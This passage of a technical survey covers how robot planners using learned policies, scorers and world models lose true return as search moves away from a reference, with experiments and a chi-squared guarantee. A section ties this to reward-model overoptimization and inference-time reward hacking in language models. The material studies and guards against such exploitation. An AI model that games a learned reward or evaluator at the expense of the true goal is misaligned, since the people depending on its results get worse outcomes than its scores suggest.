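Suppose the second round could draw its proposals exactly from the first round's weighted distribution. The exponential weights would then multiply, giving $q\exp(2\hat J/\lambda)$ after two rounds and $q\exp(k\hat J/\lambda)$ after $k$. This is the result of a single round at temperature $\lambda/k$. In the four-plan example, three rounds at a temperature of 1 raise the best plan's weight from 0.64 to 0.95. Thirty rounds cut the price of distance to a thirtieth. (Real planners refit a Gaussian instead of keeping the exact distribution, so the equivalence is only approximate.)

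CEM has the same problem, and long plans make it worse. Suppose a plan has 80 numbers and predicted return rises equally with each of them. CEM starts at the reference with a standard deviation of 1 for every number, draws a very large sample, keeps the top 10% and refits. The first round moves each number by only 0.2. After 30 rounds, each has moved by about 5.5, and the plan is 49 units from the reference, compared with about 9 for a typical plan in the first round. Under the starting Gaussian, the final plan's log-density is about 1,200 below the peak, compared with 40 for a typical sample.

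CEM narrows its samples each round, which slows the drift. With one number in the plan, the spread shrinks so fast that the plan never moves more than about 3 units. With 80 numbers, each round's selection depends little on any one of them, so their spreads shrink slowly and the drift continues.

A planner can stay near the reference policy in later sampling rounds if it adds an explicit penalty for moving away, returns to the policy's distribution each round, or restricts where the samples can go. If the policy only sets the starting point, nothing keeps the later rounds near it.

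### A policy that sets only the starting plan

*PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026), a preprint, uses a large pretrained robot policy to set CEM's initial mean, while the initial spread is a fixed setting. A video model turns a written instruction into images of intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding a cup. For each stage, CEM searches for actions whose predicted outcome matches the image. The search can leave the policy's plan whenever the world model predicts a lower cost elsewhere. Liu, Cui and Desingh intend this because their policy is weak.

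On four pick-and-place tasks with a real robot arm, the policy alone succeeded in 11 of 80 trials. The planner succeeded in 55 with the policy as its starting point and in 44 without it. Eight of the 11 additional successes came from picking up a pencil case, and on another task the planner did slightly worse with the policy. These plans were only two steps long, with four numbers per step, so prediction errors had few steps over which to compound.

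The simulation experiments also used weaker policies, trained on fewer demonstrations. On medium-length Push-T tasks, the policy trained on 10 demonstrations succeeded in only 3.3% of runs by itself. Starting the search from this policy still raised the success rate at which the planner leveled off as computation increased, which a fitted curve put at 48%, up from 34%. With the policy trained on 30 demonstrations, the planner passed 60% after 8 seconds of planning per call, compared with only 33% after 50 seconds without a policy.

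The policy seems to help more by improving the search than by restraining the planner. On identical planning problems, CEM needed four iterations with the policy to reach the predicted cost it reached in ten without it, and its final predicted cost was 24.1% lower with the policy. If the policy had mainly kept the planner away from plans whose cost the model underestimates, predicted cost should have been higher with it. The lower cost doesn't rule out some protection from such plans, because a different starting point can lead CEM to a more realistic solution. Success rates alone can't separate the two effects.

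### Sampling around the policy in every plan

Offline planners learn only from recorded data and can't try actions on the real system, so it is especially important to keep every candidate close to what the data covers. MBOP (model-based offline planning), a method from 2020, samples actions by adding a little noise to the output of a cloned policy. It applies the policy at every predicted state, so each candidate stays close to what the policy would do. It then averages the candidates with exponential weights, as MPPI does.

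Zhan, Zhu and Xu (2021), in *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning*, argue that this is too restrictive. If the recordings come from a poor policy, good actions may lie outside the narrow band of samples, and the dynamics model may still be accurate there. Their planner, MOPP, widens the band and then discards candidates that look unreliable:

1. The cloned policy outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each action dimension. MOPP rescales the standard deviations so that the largest equals a setting $\sigma_M$. For example, with $\sigma_M=0.5$, standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.25 and 0.5.
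2. It samples several actions from this wider Gaussian and keeps the one with the highest value under a network trained to estimate the return of the recorded behaviour. This is a small best-of-N at every step of the plan.
3. It predicts the next state with one of three dynamics models and records how much the three disagree, as the largest squared difference between any two predictions.
4. After completing all the candidates, it removes every plan in which the disagreement exceeds a threshold $L$ at any step. If fewer than 20% of the plans survive, it adds back the least uncertain of the others until it has 20%.
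5. It averages the remaining plans with exponential weights.

MOPP can also blend each sampled action with the previous plan, but its settings for the simulated hopper and cheetah give the previous plan zero weight. The samples therefore stay centred on the policy at every step, and because there is only one round of sampling, no later refit can move them away from it. Widening the sampling distribution does weaken the constraint, however. In the example in step 1, the standard deviations grow by a factor of 2.5, so the equivalent L2 weight falls by a factor of 6.25, even before the planner picks actions by value.

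Zhan and colleagues compared MOPP with MBOP on 12 combinations of simulated robot and dataset. MOPP had the higher average score on 10 of them, but its lead was less than a point on three of those. On a dataset that mixes expert and mediocre behaviour from a two-legged walker, MOPP's cloned policy scored 13.5, MBOP scored 70.2 and MOPP scored 92.9, on a scale where 100 is the level of a trained expert. MOPP also uses different networks from MBOP, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wider sampling.

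Zhan and colleagues varied $\sigma_M$ on the same walker data. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 improved the score, but 1.0 made it much worse. Pruning helped at 0.5. At 1.0, most candidates were unreliable, and the rule that keeps at least 20% of candidates made the planner use some of them. A pruning threshold of 2 did better than 0.1, which excludes nearly everything unfamiliar, and better than 10, which excludes very little.

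The right width depends heavily on the data. For datasets recorded from a random policy, Zhan and colleagues set $\sigma_M$ to 1.15 on the cheetah and to 0.05 on the walker.

### Restricting the directions of search

The CEM planner by Crosby and colleagues starts around the policy's plan and moves the centre with each refit, but it samples deviations only along the 13 main directions in which recorded plans vary. Each new centre is an average of sampled plans, so it also differs from the policy's plan only along these directions, as long as later rounds keep sampling along them. Refitting therefore can't make the plan shake in a way that no recorded plan does. The plan can still drift from the policy's plan along those directions. The starting samples have 0.6 times the recorded spread, but this limits only the first round.

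Crosby and colleagues tested the choice of directions by replacing the recorded ones with generic noise that changes smoothly over time. Across four simulated kitchen tasks with 300 trials each, average success fell from 80.9% to 76.2%. The policy alone reached 65.2%, so the planner kept about two thirds of its gain with generic noise. On one of the four tasks, the noise did slightly better than the recorded directions.

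In another test on one task, they fitted the directions and the world model only to the policy's own runs, without the additional demonstrations. Success fell from 93.7% to 81.3%, still above the policy's 66.7%. They attribute the drop to narrower coverage of states and actions. The 13 directions captured less of the recorded variation, but the world model also had less training data, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

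The trial outcomes fit their caution that the restriction doesn't eliminate exploitation of the world model. Over 3,000 paired trials on ten tasks, the planner turned 369 of the policy's failures into successes and 102 of its successes into failures. A separate network, which detects stalled progress, triggered the planner in about 350 runs that would have succeeded anyway, and the planner made nearly a third of those fail. On the one task where it did more harm than good, moving a thin wine bottle, the world model predicted successful grasps that didn't happen, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. Restricting the directions of search doesn't prevent this error, because the arm moves much as it does in the recordings and only the predicted outcome is wrong.

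### Fusing the policy's distribution with the planner's own

A policy can be informative in some situations and nearly useless in others, and a planner that always samples around it can't take this into account. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, combine the policy's distribution with the planner's default one and give more weight to whichever is narrower. Their policy is a small network that receives the world model's encoding of the current image and the goal image, and predicts a mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ for every number in the plan. The planner's default has mean $\mu_\pi=0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\pi=1$, in normalised units. The *precision* of a Gaussian is one divided by its variance, and multiplying two Gaussian densities adds their precisions:

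$$\frac{1}{\sigma_f^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_\pi^2}+\frac{1}{(s\sigma_p)^2},\qquad \mu_f=\sigma_f^2\left(\frac{\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi^2}+\frac{\mu_p}{(s\sigma_p)^2}\right)$$

The *prior scale* $s$ stretches the policy's standard deviation and so weakens its influence. Suppose the policy proposes an action of 1:

| Policy's standard deviation | Prior scale | Fused mean | Fused standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
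| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

PRISM's planner then runs 30 rounds of a variant of MPPI that averages only the 30 best plans. The fused standard deviation stays fixed, but the mean moves every round. A narrow distribution therefore keeps the mean's movement in each round small without limiting how far it can move over all the rounds.

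Wang, Xia and colleagues compared this planner with the same planner without a policy on four simulated tasks. Each success rate comes from 500 episodes.

| Task | Policy's mean plan, no search | Search without the policy, 128 samples | PRISM, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 28.2% | 58.8% | 80.6% |
| Cube | 68.0% | 48.2% | 82.8% |
| TwoRoom | 75.6% | 73.4% | 81.8% |
| Reacher | 7.0% | 43.8% | 60.0% |

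With a quarter of the samples, PRISM did better on every task. It also did better than a version that starts at the policy's mean but keeps the default spread, so the narrower sampling helps in addition to the good starting point. The differences were smaller on two real robots. PRISM had 14 successes against 10 in 40 trials on one and 18 against 12 on the other, but there were too few trials to establish a gain.

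Success on Push-T and Cube peaked at a prior scale between about 0.3 and 1, and larger values gradually removed the policy's benefit. At a scale of 10,000, success was 59% on Push-T and 43% on Cube, compared with 57% and 44% without the policy. This follows from the formula, since the fused distribution at that scale is practically the default one.

They also damaged the policy by replacing the actions in some of its training episodes with random ones, while leaving the world model intact:

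| Episodes with random actions | Push-T: predicted standard deviation and success | Cube: predicted standard deviation and success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 and 85.4% | 0.60 and 83.0% |
| 25% | 1.96 and 72.0% | 0.96 and 52.7% |
| 50% | 3.08 and 66.7% | 1.18 and 52.7% |
| 100% | 4.49 and 60.7% | 1.51 and 46.7% |
| Search without the policy | 58.8% | 48.2% |

The damaged policies predict larger standard deviations, so the fusion gives them less weight, and even the worst one does little harm. With half the episodes corrupted and 32 samples, fusion reached 62.0% on Push-T, compared with 56.0% for searching without a policy. A planner that used the same policy's mean and spread directly, with the spread capped at the default, reached only 45.0%. On Cube, fusion and direct use tied, and corrupting a quarter of the episodes removed most of the benefit, although the policy still had about half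 the weight in the fused mean.

Damage from random labels is easy to detect because it directly raises the variance that the network learns to predict. Consistently wrong demonstrations would produce a confident but wrong policy, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge can make planning worse. The fusion also replaces a policy that has two routes around an obstacle with a single Gaussian, which can end up centred on the obstacle.

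The fusion has another weakness as a guard against model errors, which these experiments don't test. The planner searches more widely when the policy is uncertain, and a good policy should be uncertain in unfamiliar states. PRISM trains the policy and the world model on the same recordings, so the world model is probably least accurate in those states too. The planner would then search most widely where its predictions are least reliable. The corruption test didn't reveal this problem because the world model stayed accurate, so the planner could safely fall back on it.

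When CEM replaces MPPI, little of the fused distribution survives the repeated refits. With 32 samples on Push-T, CEM succeeded in 12.7% of episodes without the policy, 25.3% with the fused start and 41.3% when it started at the policy's mean with the default spread. Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap between the fused start and the policy-mean start by raising the fused version's minimum starting spread, but even a minimum of 1, about twice its usual spread, left success near 25%. At that setting, the two versions start with the same spread and differ only in their starting mean, which the fusion pulls towards zero, so the remaining gap must come from the mean. On Cube, the fused start did better than the policy-mean start at every sample size. The starting distribution hardly mattered on Push-T with 128 samples, where both versions reached 92.7% and CEM without the policy reached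 90.7%.

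## What happens to true return as the planner is allowed to move further?

Wider sampling improved MOPP's performance up to a point and then reduced it, but MOPP learned both its dynamics and its values, so errors in either could have caused the decline. Bakshi and Bose removed errors in the dynamics by planning with the exact simulator, and varied how strongly the planner favoured plans with a high learned reward. Their experiment is the most direct measurement so far of how true return changes as a planner moves away from its reference.

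### The planner, the scorers and the controls

At every step, the planner runs the cloned policy in the simulator for 20 steps to get a reference plan. It makes 256 copies of that plan, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each number in them, and clips the results to the permitted range. It then takes MPPI's weighted average of the copies and executes the first action. Gentle search uses a temperature of 3, while hard search uses 0.01, which comes close to picking the top-rated plan.

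The scorers are small networks, five trained on each set of preference labels. Two tasks use running robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each robot and agreed with the true ranking on 73% of the HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of the Hopper pairs. The other tasks use a robot arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. For these, a program that imitates a noisy labeller judged up to 2,000 pairs and was right on 86–88% of them. The two authors also labelled several hundred drawer and plate pairs blind. They called 13–18% of the pairs ties and were right on more than 97% of the rest.

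Three controls help locate the cause of a drop in true return. The first is a planner that uses the true reward as a perfect scorer, the second is the cloned policy without planning, and the third is a planner that gives all 256 plans equal weight. Equal weights don't reproduce the clone's action because clipping shifts the average. For example, if the clone's action is at the upper limit of 1, half of the noisy copies land above 1 and are clipped to 1, the other half stay below it, and the average is 0.8.

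The work is a preprint, and all of its tasks are simulated. Most results average 10 runs, and some average 20. Each set of 10 runs uses five scorers with two starting states each, and all five scorers learned from the same labels. The reported standard errors therefore don't measure how much the results would change with a different batch of labels.

### Gentle and hard search

The table gives true returns, with successful runs in brackets for the arm.

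| Task and labels | Clone | Equal weights | Learned scorer, gentle | Learned scorer, hard | Perfect scorer, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 233 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 418 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 707 (18/20) | 504 (11/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 851 (20/20) | 216 (0/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
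| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) | 950 (20/20) | 436 (15/20) | 1,139 (10/10) |

On HalfCheetah, harder search lowered true return from 480 to 262 with the learned reward and raised it from 884 to 980 with the perfect one. The two planners differ only in their reward, so errors in the learned reward caused the decline. The evidence that harder search with the learned reward did worse than the clone is weaker, because the clone's return of 412 has a standard error of 114.

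The largest loss was on the drawer task. With one author's 300 labels, gentle search did as well as equal weights, opening the drawer every time. At temperatures of 0.1 and below, the planner never opened it in 20 runs, although the clone it sampled from always opened it. Combining both authors' labels did not help.

On the plate task, hard search earned a return of 1,066 with 300 human labels and 499 with synthetic labels for the same pairs, so human labels aren't worse in general. More labels helped on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 synthetic labels, moving from gentle to hard search raised return from 899 to 948 on the drawer task but lowered it from 977 to 319 on the plate task.

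On the window task, search helped regardless of the number of labels. Equal weights gave a true return of 295, and hard search gave between 375 and 392. So hard search with a learned scorer doesn't always lower the return, even with the same robot arm and kind of labels.

Hopper is the only task where harder search lowers return even with the perfect scorer. At temperatures of 1 and below, the robot fell before the end of the episode in most runs, and the 20-step return does not count falls that happen after those 20 steps. Under hard search, return was 40 lower with the learned scorer than with the perfect one, which is within the noise. Scorer error shows more clearly under gentle search, where return was 468 with the learned scorer and 575 with the perfect one.

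Bakshi and Bose repeated the comparison with other horizons and amounts of sampling noise. Hard search still lost return, except on HalfCheetah with less noise, where the samples stay closer to the clone. They also tried a CEM planner that used the average of the five scorers plus a bonus for their disagreement. It was the strongest optimiser they tested when given the perfect scorer, but it did worst on the arm with learned scorers. On the plate task its return was 68 and it never succeeded. Removing the bonus or matching MPPI's computing budget did not prevent the collapse. This fits the calculation that repeated refits move CEM far from its starting point, though Bakshi and Bose don't report how far it moved.

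### True return as a function of distance

Temperatures are hard to compare between tasks because their effect depends on how much the predicted returns vary. Bakshi and Bose therefore plotted true return against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL measures how far the planner's weights have moved from equal weights. Within each task, the results for single scorers fall close to one curve,

$$\text{gain}(d)=a\,d-b\,d^2$$

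where the gain is measured from equal weights. The fits explain 79–99% of the variance. If $a$ and $b$ are positive, the gain peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance.

With 256 proposed plans, the distance $d$ can't exceed $\sqrt{\ln256}\approx2.35$. It is 1.0 when the weight is spread equally over the best 94 plans, and 1.2 when it is spread equally over the best 61.

The curves have three shapes:

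- On HalfCheetah and Hopper, return rises and then falls, with peaks near 1.2 and 1.0.
- On the drawer and plate tasks with 500 synthetic labels, return falls from the start, so $a$ is negative.
- On the window task, return rises throughout.

The peak on HalfCheetah implies that the gain disappears near a distance of 2.4, which is almost exactly the farthest the planner can move. This agrees with the table, where hard search had a return only 29 higher than equal weights.

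The straight part of the curve follows from a short calculation. At a high temperature $\lambda$, MPPI multiplies the weight of plan $i$ by about $1+(\hat J_i-\bar J)/\lambda$, where $\bar J$ is the mean predicted return. The average true return then rises by the covariance of true and predicted return divided by $\lambda$, which is $\rho\,\sigma_J\sigma_{\hat J}/\lambda$. Here $\rho$ is the correlation of true and predicted return across the proposals, and $\sigma_J$ and $\sigma_{\hat J}$ are their standard deviations. The KL divergence is about $\sigma_{\hat J}^2/(2\lambda^2)$, so $d\approx\sigma_{\hat J}/(\sqrt2\,\lambda)$. Substituting this removes both the temperature and the scorer's scale:

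$$\text{gain}\approx\sqrt2\,\rho\,\sigma_J\,d$$

Small moves therefore help if the scorer ranks the proposals better than chance, and hurt if it ranks them worse. For larger moves, the same reasoning applies to the weights that the planner has already reached. Lowering the temperature further raises the average true return exactly as long as true and predicted return are positively correlated under those weights. Take the four plans with predicted returns of 0, 1, 2 and 3 again, and let their true returns be 0, 2, 3 and 1:

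| Temperature | Distance $d$ | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 1.53 |
| 0.3 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Near 0 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

The correlation over all four plans is 0.4, so search helps at first. As the weight concentrates on the last two plans, which the scorer ranks in the wrong order, the correlation turns negative and the return falls. The calculation doesn't imply that the curve is a parabola, and the $b\,d^2$ term is only an empirical fit.

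The executed return also includes a loss from adding noise to the clone's plan. The curve starts from equal weights, which did worse than the clone in every setting in the table. On most tasks, the noise lowered true plan return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and choosing among the noisy plans recovered only part of that. On the window task, the noise lowered it by 0.33 and selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0, so the planner did better than the clone.

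The planner also got similar returns when it moved equally far under a different weighting rule. Bakshi and Bose tested the weights that solve the problem with a chi-squared penalty instead of a KL penalty. Curves fitted only to the exponential weights predicted the returns of the chi-squared weights with an error of 16–57% of the spread in those returns. Bakshi and Bose conclude that chi-squared weights help mainly because they move the planner less.

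### The same axis in language models

Both the axis and the quadratic form come from research on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised a language model's answers against them. For best-of-$n$, the large model's score followed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. They chose this formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

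For reinforcement learning, the best fit was $d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$, and training moved the model much further for the same change in score. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare different optimisers. For a planner, the distance at which MPPI's return peaks may not be a good limit for CEM or gradient search. The two sets of curves also measure distance differently, since a language model's distance covers a whole answer, while the planner's covers one choice among 256 proposals, which it repeats 150 or 200 times in an episode.

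In their reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty made the model stop earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the curve. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. The result resembles the one for chi-squared weights, which also mainly affected the position reached on the curve.

Newer work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured accuracy instead of a large model's scores. As they increased the number of sampled answers to 512, accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. On a set of hard reasoning problems, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

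How far an optimiser can usefully move also depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the peak of each best-of-$n$ curve. The peak gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% over this 500-fold range. For their smallest models, $\ln M$ fits almost as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ does not. Bakshi and Bose similarly found that on the drawer task the initial slope $a$ rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels and becomes positive at about 1,200 labels. On the plate task, 2,000 labels were not enough to make it positive.

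True reward can follow shapes other than a rise and then a fall. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that true reward under best-of-$n$ has at most one turning point, which leaves four cases. Three match the shapes that the planners produced, and in the fourth, true reward falls and then rises. They state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose an answer is good unless the reward model ranks it in the bottom half, or between the top 1% and the top 0.01%. Best-of-$n$ returns a good answer 49% of the time with one sample, 93% with six, 6% with 500 and 99% with 50,000. The claim does hold for best-of-$n$ if average true reward has at most one turning point along the reward model's ranking.

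### Why accurate scorers can rank plans badly

Researchers usually check a scorer by measuring its accuracy on labelled pairs it hasn't seen in training. In these experiments, that accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.97. The drawer scorer trained on human labels had the highest accuracy, but hard search using that scorer never opened the drawer.

Bakshi and Bose compared this check with the correlation $\rho$ between true and predicted return over the planner's own 256 proposals. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its $\rho$ was 0.07. The hopper scorer's step-by-step ratings correlated at only 0.08 with the true reward on the labelled data, but its $\rho$ was 0.66. Across 13 settings, the held-out checks were unrelated to $\rho$.

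The two tests require different comparisons. Each labelled pair for the arm consists of two 50-step clips from runs with very different amounts of noise, so the drawer may open in one clip and not in the other. The proposals are 20-step variations on a single plan from a single state, and most differ only slightly. A scorer can be good at comparing the clips without having learned much about comparing the proposals.

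An experiment with the human drawer labels supports this explanation. The author had labeled 55 of the 300 pairs as ties. When Bakshi and Bose replaced all the labels with the true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well after they removed 55 pairs at random. When they removed the 55 tied pairs instead, it never opened the drawer, although every remaining label was correct. The close pairs evidently carried information that the planner needed and that a person can't easily supply.

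The correlation $\rho$ predicts the start of the curve well at any one state. The slope calculated from $\rho$ was within 6% of the measured slope in 11 of the 13 settings, though this mostly confirms that the approximation is accurate. Predicting the return of a whole episode is harder. On the drawer task, a $\rho$ of 0.07 implies a tiny gain, but the planner lost return from the start of the curve. The $\rho$ values were measured at states along the clone's path, and the planner visits other states. In every setting with exploitation except HalfCheetah, the scorers ranked proposals less accurately at the states that hard search reached than at those on the clone's path.

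### Two patterns of exploitation

To see what the planner was exploiting, Bakshi and Bose used the scorer to rate the episodes the robot actually carried out. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, this rating rose sharply as the search went from gentle to hard, while true return fell. In a recorded run, the arm moved to a corner of the workspace that never appeared in the data and stayed there. They interpret this as the planner finding states that the scorer rates too highly.

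On the plate task, and on the drawer task with human labels, the scorer's rating of the executed episode fell along with true return. Each plan looked good when the planner chose it, but the planner replaced it at the next step and never obtained the predicted reward. With the human labels, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The paper compares this to the optimizer's curse, repeated at every step.

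The patterns are their interpretation, not an established mechanism, and other measurements complicate it. They added up how much the planner's selection changed the true 20-step return at each step of an episode. On the drawer task, the total was −151 with synthetic labels, −373 with human labels and +632 with the perfect scorer, so the learned scorers selected worse plans. On the plate task, the total was positive, meaning the selected plans were better over 20 steps, but executing their first actions made the rest of the episode worse. The short horizon alone can't explain that loss, because the perfect scorer used the same horizon and earned 1,139.

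Unfamiliar states alone don't explain why a planner exploits model errors. On the window task, most visited states lay outside the labelled data even without search, and search still helped.

### Learned dynamics and camera images

Real robots have no exact simulator to plan with, so Bakshi and Bose repeated two tasks with five dynamics networks trained on recorded transitions. All the results in this table are for hard search:

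| Dynamics and scorer | HalfCheetah | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact dynamics, perfect scorer | 980 | 1,090 |
| Learned dynamics, perfect scorer | 688 | 1,013 |
| Exact dynamics, learned scorer | 262 | 504 |
| Learned dynamics, learned scorer | 255 | 650 |

Learned dynamics lowered return somewhat, but with a perfect scorer the planner still beat the clone on both tasks. The learned scorer lowered return much more. When both were learned, harder search still reduced return, from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. The relative harm from the dynamics and the scorer may differ in other systems. On Wall, for example, Tian and colleagues traced most of the harm to a dynamics model with a data error.

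A scorer that used camera images instead of exact positions did worse, although it was trained on the same 500 drawer labels and had almost the same held-out accuracy (0.87 against 0.88). The planner's return with this scorer fell from 791 with gentle search to 283 with hard search, and the drawer opened in 1 of 10 runs.

### Best-of-N on robots

In another test, the robot chose among $N$ single actions instead of plans. Bakshi and Bose made the candidates by adding noise to the clone's action, so a single random candidate did worse than the clone, with returns of 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate. A perfect scorer recovered the clone's return for every $N$. With a scorer trained on 500 synthetic pairs, choosing among 16 candidates gave returns of only 530 and 375, well below a random candidate's. With 2,000 pairs, choosing by score beat choosing at random for every $N$. Choosing the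 best of 16 moves the distribution of actions by a KL divergence of only 1.8, so a poor scorer can reduce return even when the distribution moves only a short distance.

Large pretrained robot policies give more encouraging results. In *DIVER*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on the successes and failures of such a policy and used it to choose among the policy's own proposals. On ten long simulated tasks, success rose from 83.5% without selection to 84.0% with 4 candidates and 89.3% with 32. On a real robot arm, choosing among 16 candidates raised successes from 56 to 69 in 96 trials. The candidates came from a strong policy without added noise, so most were plausible actions, and the scorer learned from that policy's behaviour. They tested no more than 32 candidates, so success could still decline with more.

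The comparison also includes a rule that ignores success and picks the candidate in the densest cluster of proposals. With the same policy, its success rate stayed between 82.3% and 84.5%. Choosing candidates typical of the reference policy prevented a large loss in this case but brought almost no gain.

*RoboMonkey* (2025) compared two scorers on identical candidate actions from another pretrained policy. The actions chosen by a value function trained on recorded data got worse beyond 8 candidates, while those chosen by RoboMonkey's own scorer kept improving up to 64. Since the policy and candidates were the same, the difference must come from the scorers. The comparison measures errors in single actions, not completed tasks.

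## How strong should the penalty be, and what can it guarantee?

On some tasks in the previous section, true return peaked at a moderate distance from equal weights, while on others any move away from equal weights lowered it. The predicted returns don't show which case applies. The planner can compute its predicted gain and how far its weights have moved. Bakshi and Bose prove that these two numbers give a lower bound on the true gain if we also know how much the scorer's errors vary.

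### A bound on the true gain

Suppose a planner executes proposal $i$ with probability $p_i$, and let $w_i=Np_i$ be the factor by which this differs from equal weighting. The true gain $\Delta$ over equal weighting is the average of $(w_i-1)J_i$ across the $N$ proposals, and the predicted gain $\hat\Delta$ is the average of $(w_i-1)\hat J_i$. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the errors $e_i=\hat J_i-J_i$:

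$$\hat\Delta-\Delta=\frac1N\sum_i(w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e)$$

Subtracting the mean error $\bar e$ changes nothing because the terms $w_i-1$ add up to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average of products is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Hence

$$|\hat\Delta-\Delta|\le\sigma_e\,s,\qquad s=\sqrt{\chi^2(p\|q)}$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the *error spread*, the standard deviation of the error across the proposals, and $s$ is the square root of the chi-squared divergence from equal weights. The true gain is therefore at least $\hat\Delta-\sigma_es$.

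In the earlier example, four plans have predicted returns of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the error spread is 1, putting all the weight on the top plan gives a predicted gain of 1.5 and a distance of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, so the guarantee is $1.5-1.73=-0.23$. This worst case occurs if the scorer overrates the top plan by 1.73 and underrates each of the others by 0.58. The error spread is then 1, the true returns are 0.58, 1.58, 2.58 and 1.27, and the top plan is 0.23 worse than the average of 1.5.

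### The weights with the best guarantee

Other weights do better in the same example:

| Weighting | Factors $w_i$ | Distance $s$ | Predicted gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best chi-squared weights | 0, 0.52, 1.33, 2.15 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Exponential, temperature 1.5 | 0.28, 0.55, 1.07, 2.09 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Exponential, temperature 1 | 0.13, 0.35, 0.95, 2.58 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
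| Top plan only | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1.73 | 1.50 | −0.23 |

Bakshi and Bose's theorem states that the weights with the highest guarantee always have the form

$$w_i=\max\!\left(0,\frac{\hat J_i-c}{\lambda}\right)\quad\text{with}\quad\lambda s=\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the error spread the planner assumes and $c$ makes the weights average 1. These weights also maximise predicted return minus $\lambda/2$ times the chi-squared divergence. The condition on the temperature is easy to apply, because the planner can compute $s$ from its own weights. The product $\lambda s$ falls as the search gets harder, so the planner can find the right temperature by bisection. In the example, $\lambda=1.22$ and $s=0.82$, and their product is 1.

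Under the worst error for these weights, the true returns are 1.22, 1.59, 1.59 and 1.59. The three plans still in use are then equally good, so shifting weight between them would not change the expected return. The guaranteed gain of 0.09 comes entirely from dropping the lowest-rated plan.

The theorem also shows that no gain can be guaranteed when the assumed error spread is at least as large as the spread of the predicted returns, which is 1.12 here. An error of that size could account for every difference between the predicted returns, with all four plans truly earning 1.5. No selection would then gain anything, so equal weights have the best guarantee. With a smaller error spread of 0.5, choosing only the top plan guarantees a gain of 0.63, close to the best possible 0.65.

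Picking the top plan becomes riskier with more samples. Suppose the predicted returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the error spread is 0.5. The guarantee for the top plan is about 0.16 with 4 samples, −0.17 with 16 and −5.2 with 256. The highest predicted return grows slowly with the number of samples $N$, while the worst-case error on a single plan grows with $\sqrt{N-1}$, because the whole error spread can come from that one plan.

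Results are usually much better than this worst case. Bakshi and Bose gave the rule the true error spread at 2,042 simulated states. It never selected worse plans than equal weighting, and it gained an average of 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations of plan return, depending on the setting. Exponential weights at a temperature of 0.01 gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings. But at their worst state in each setting, they lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations, and a planner that searches 150 times per episode has many chances to reach such a state.

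### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound needs the error spread in the scorer's own units, which preference labels don't fix, because multiplying every reward by two leaves the order of the clips unchanged. Bakshi and Bose choose the units by a least-squares fit of predicted to true return, and the error spread becomes

$$\sigma_e=\sigma_{\hat J}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

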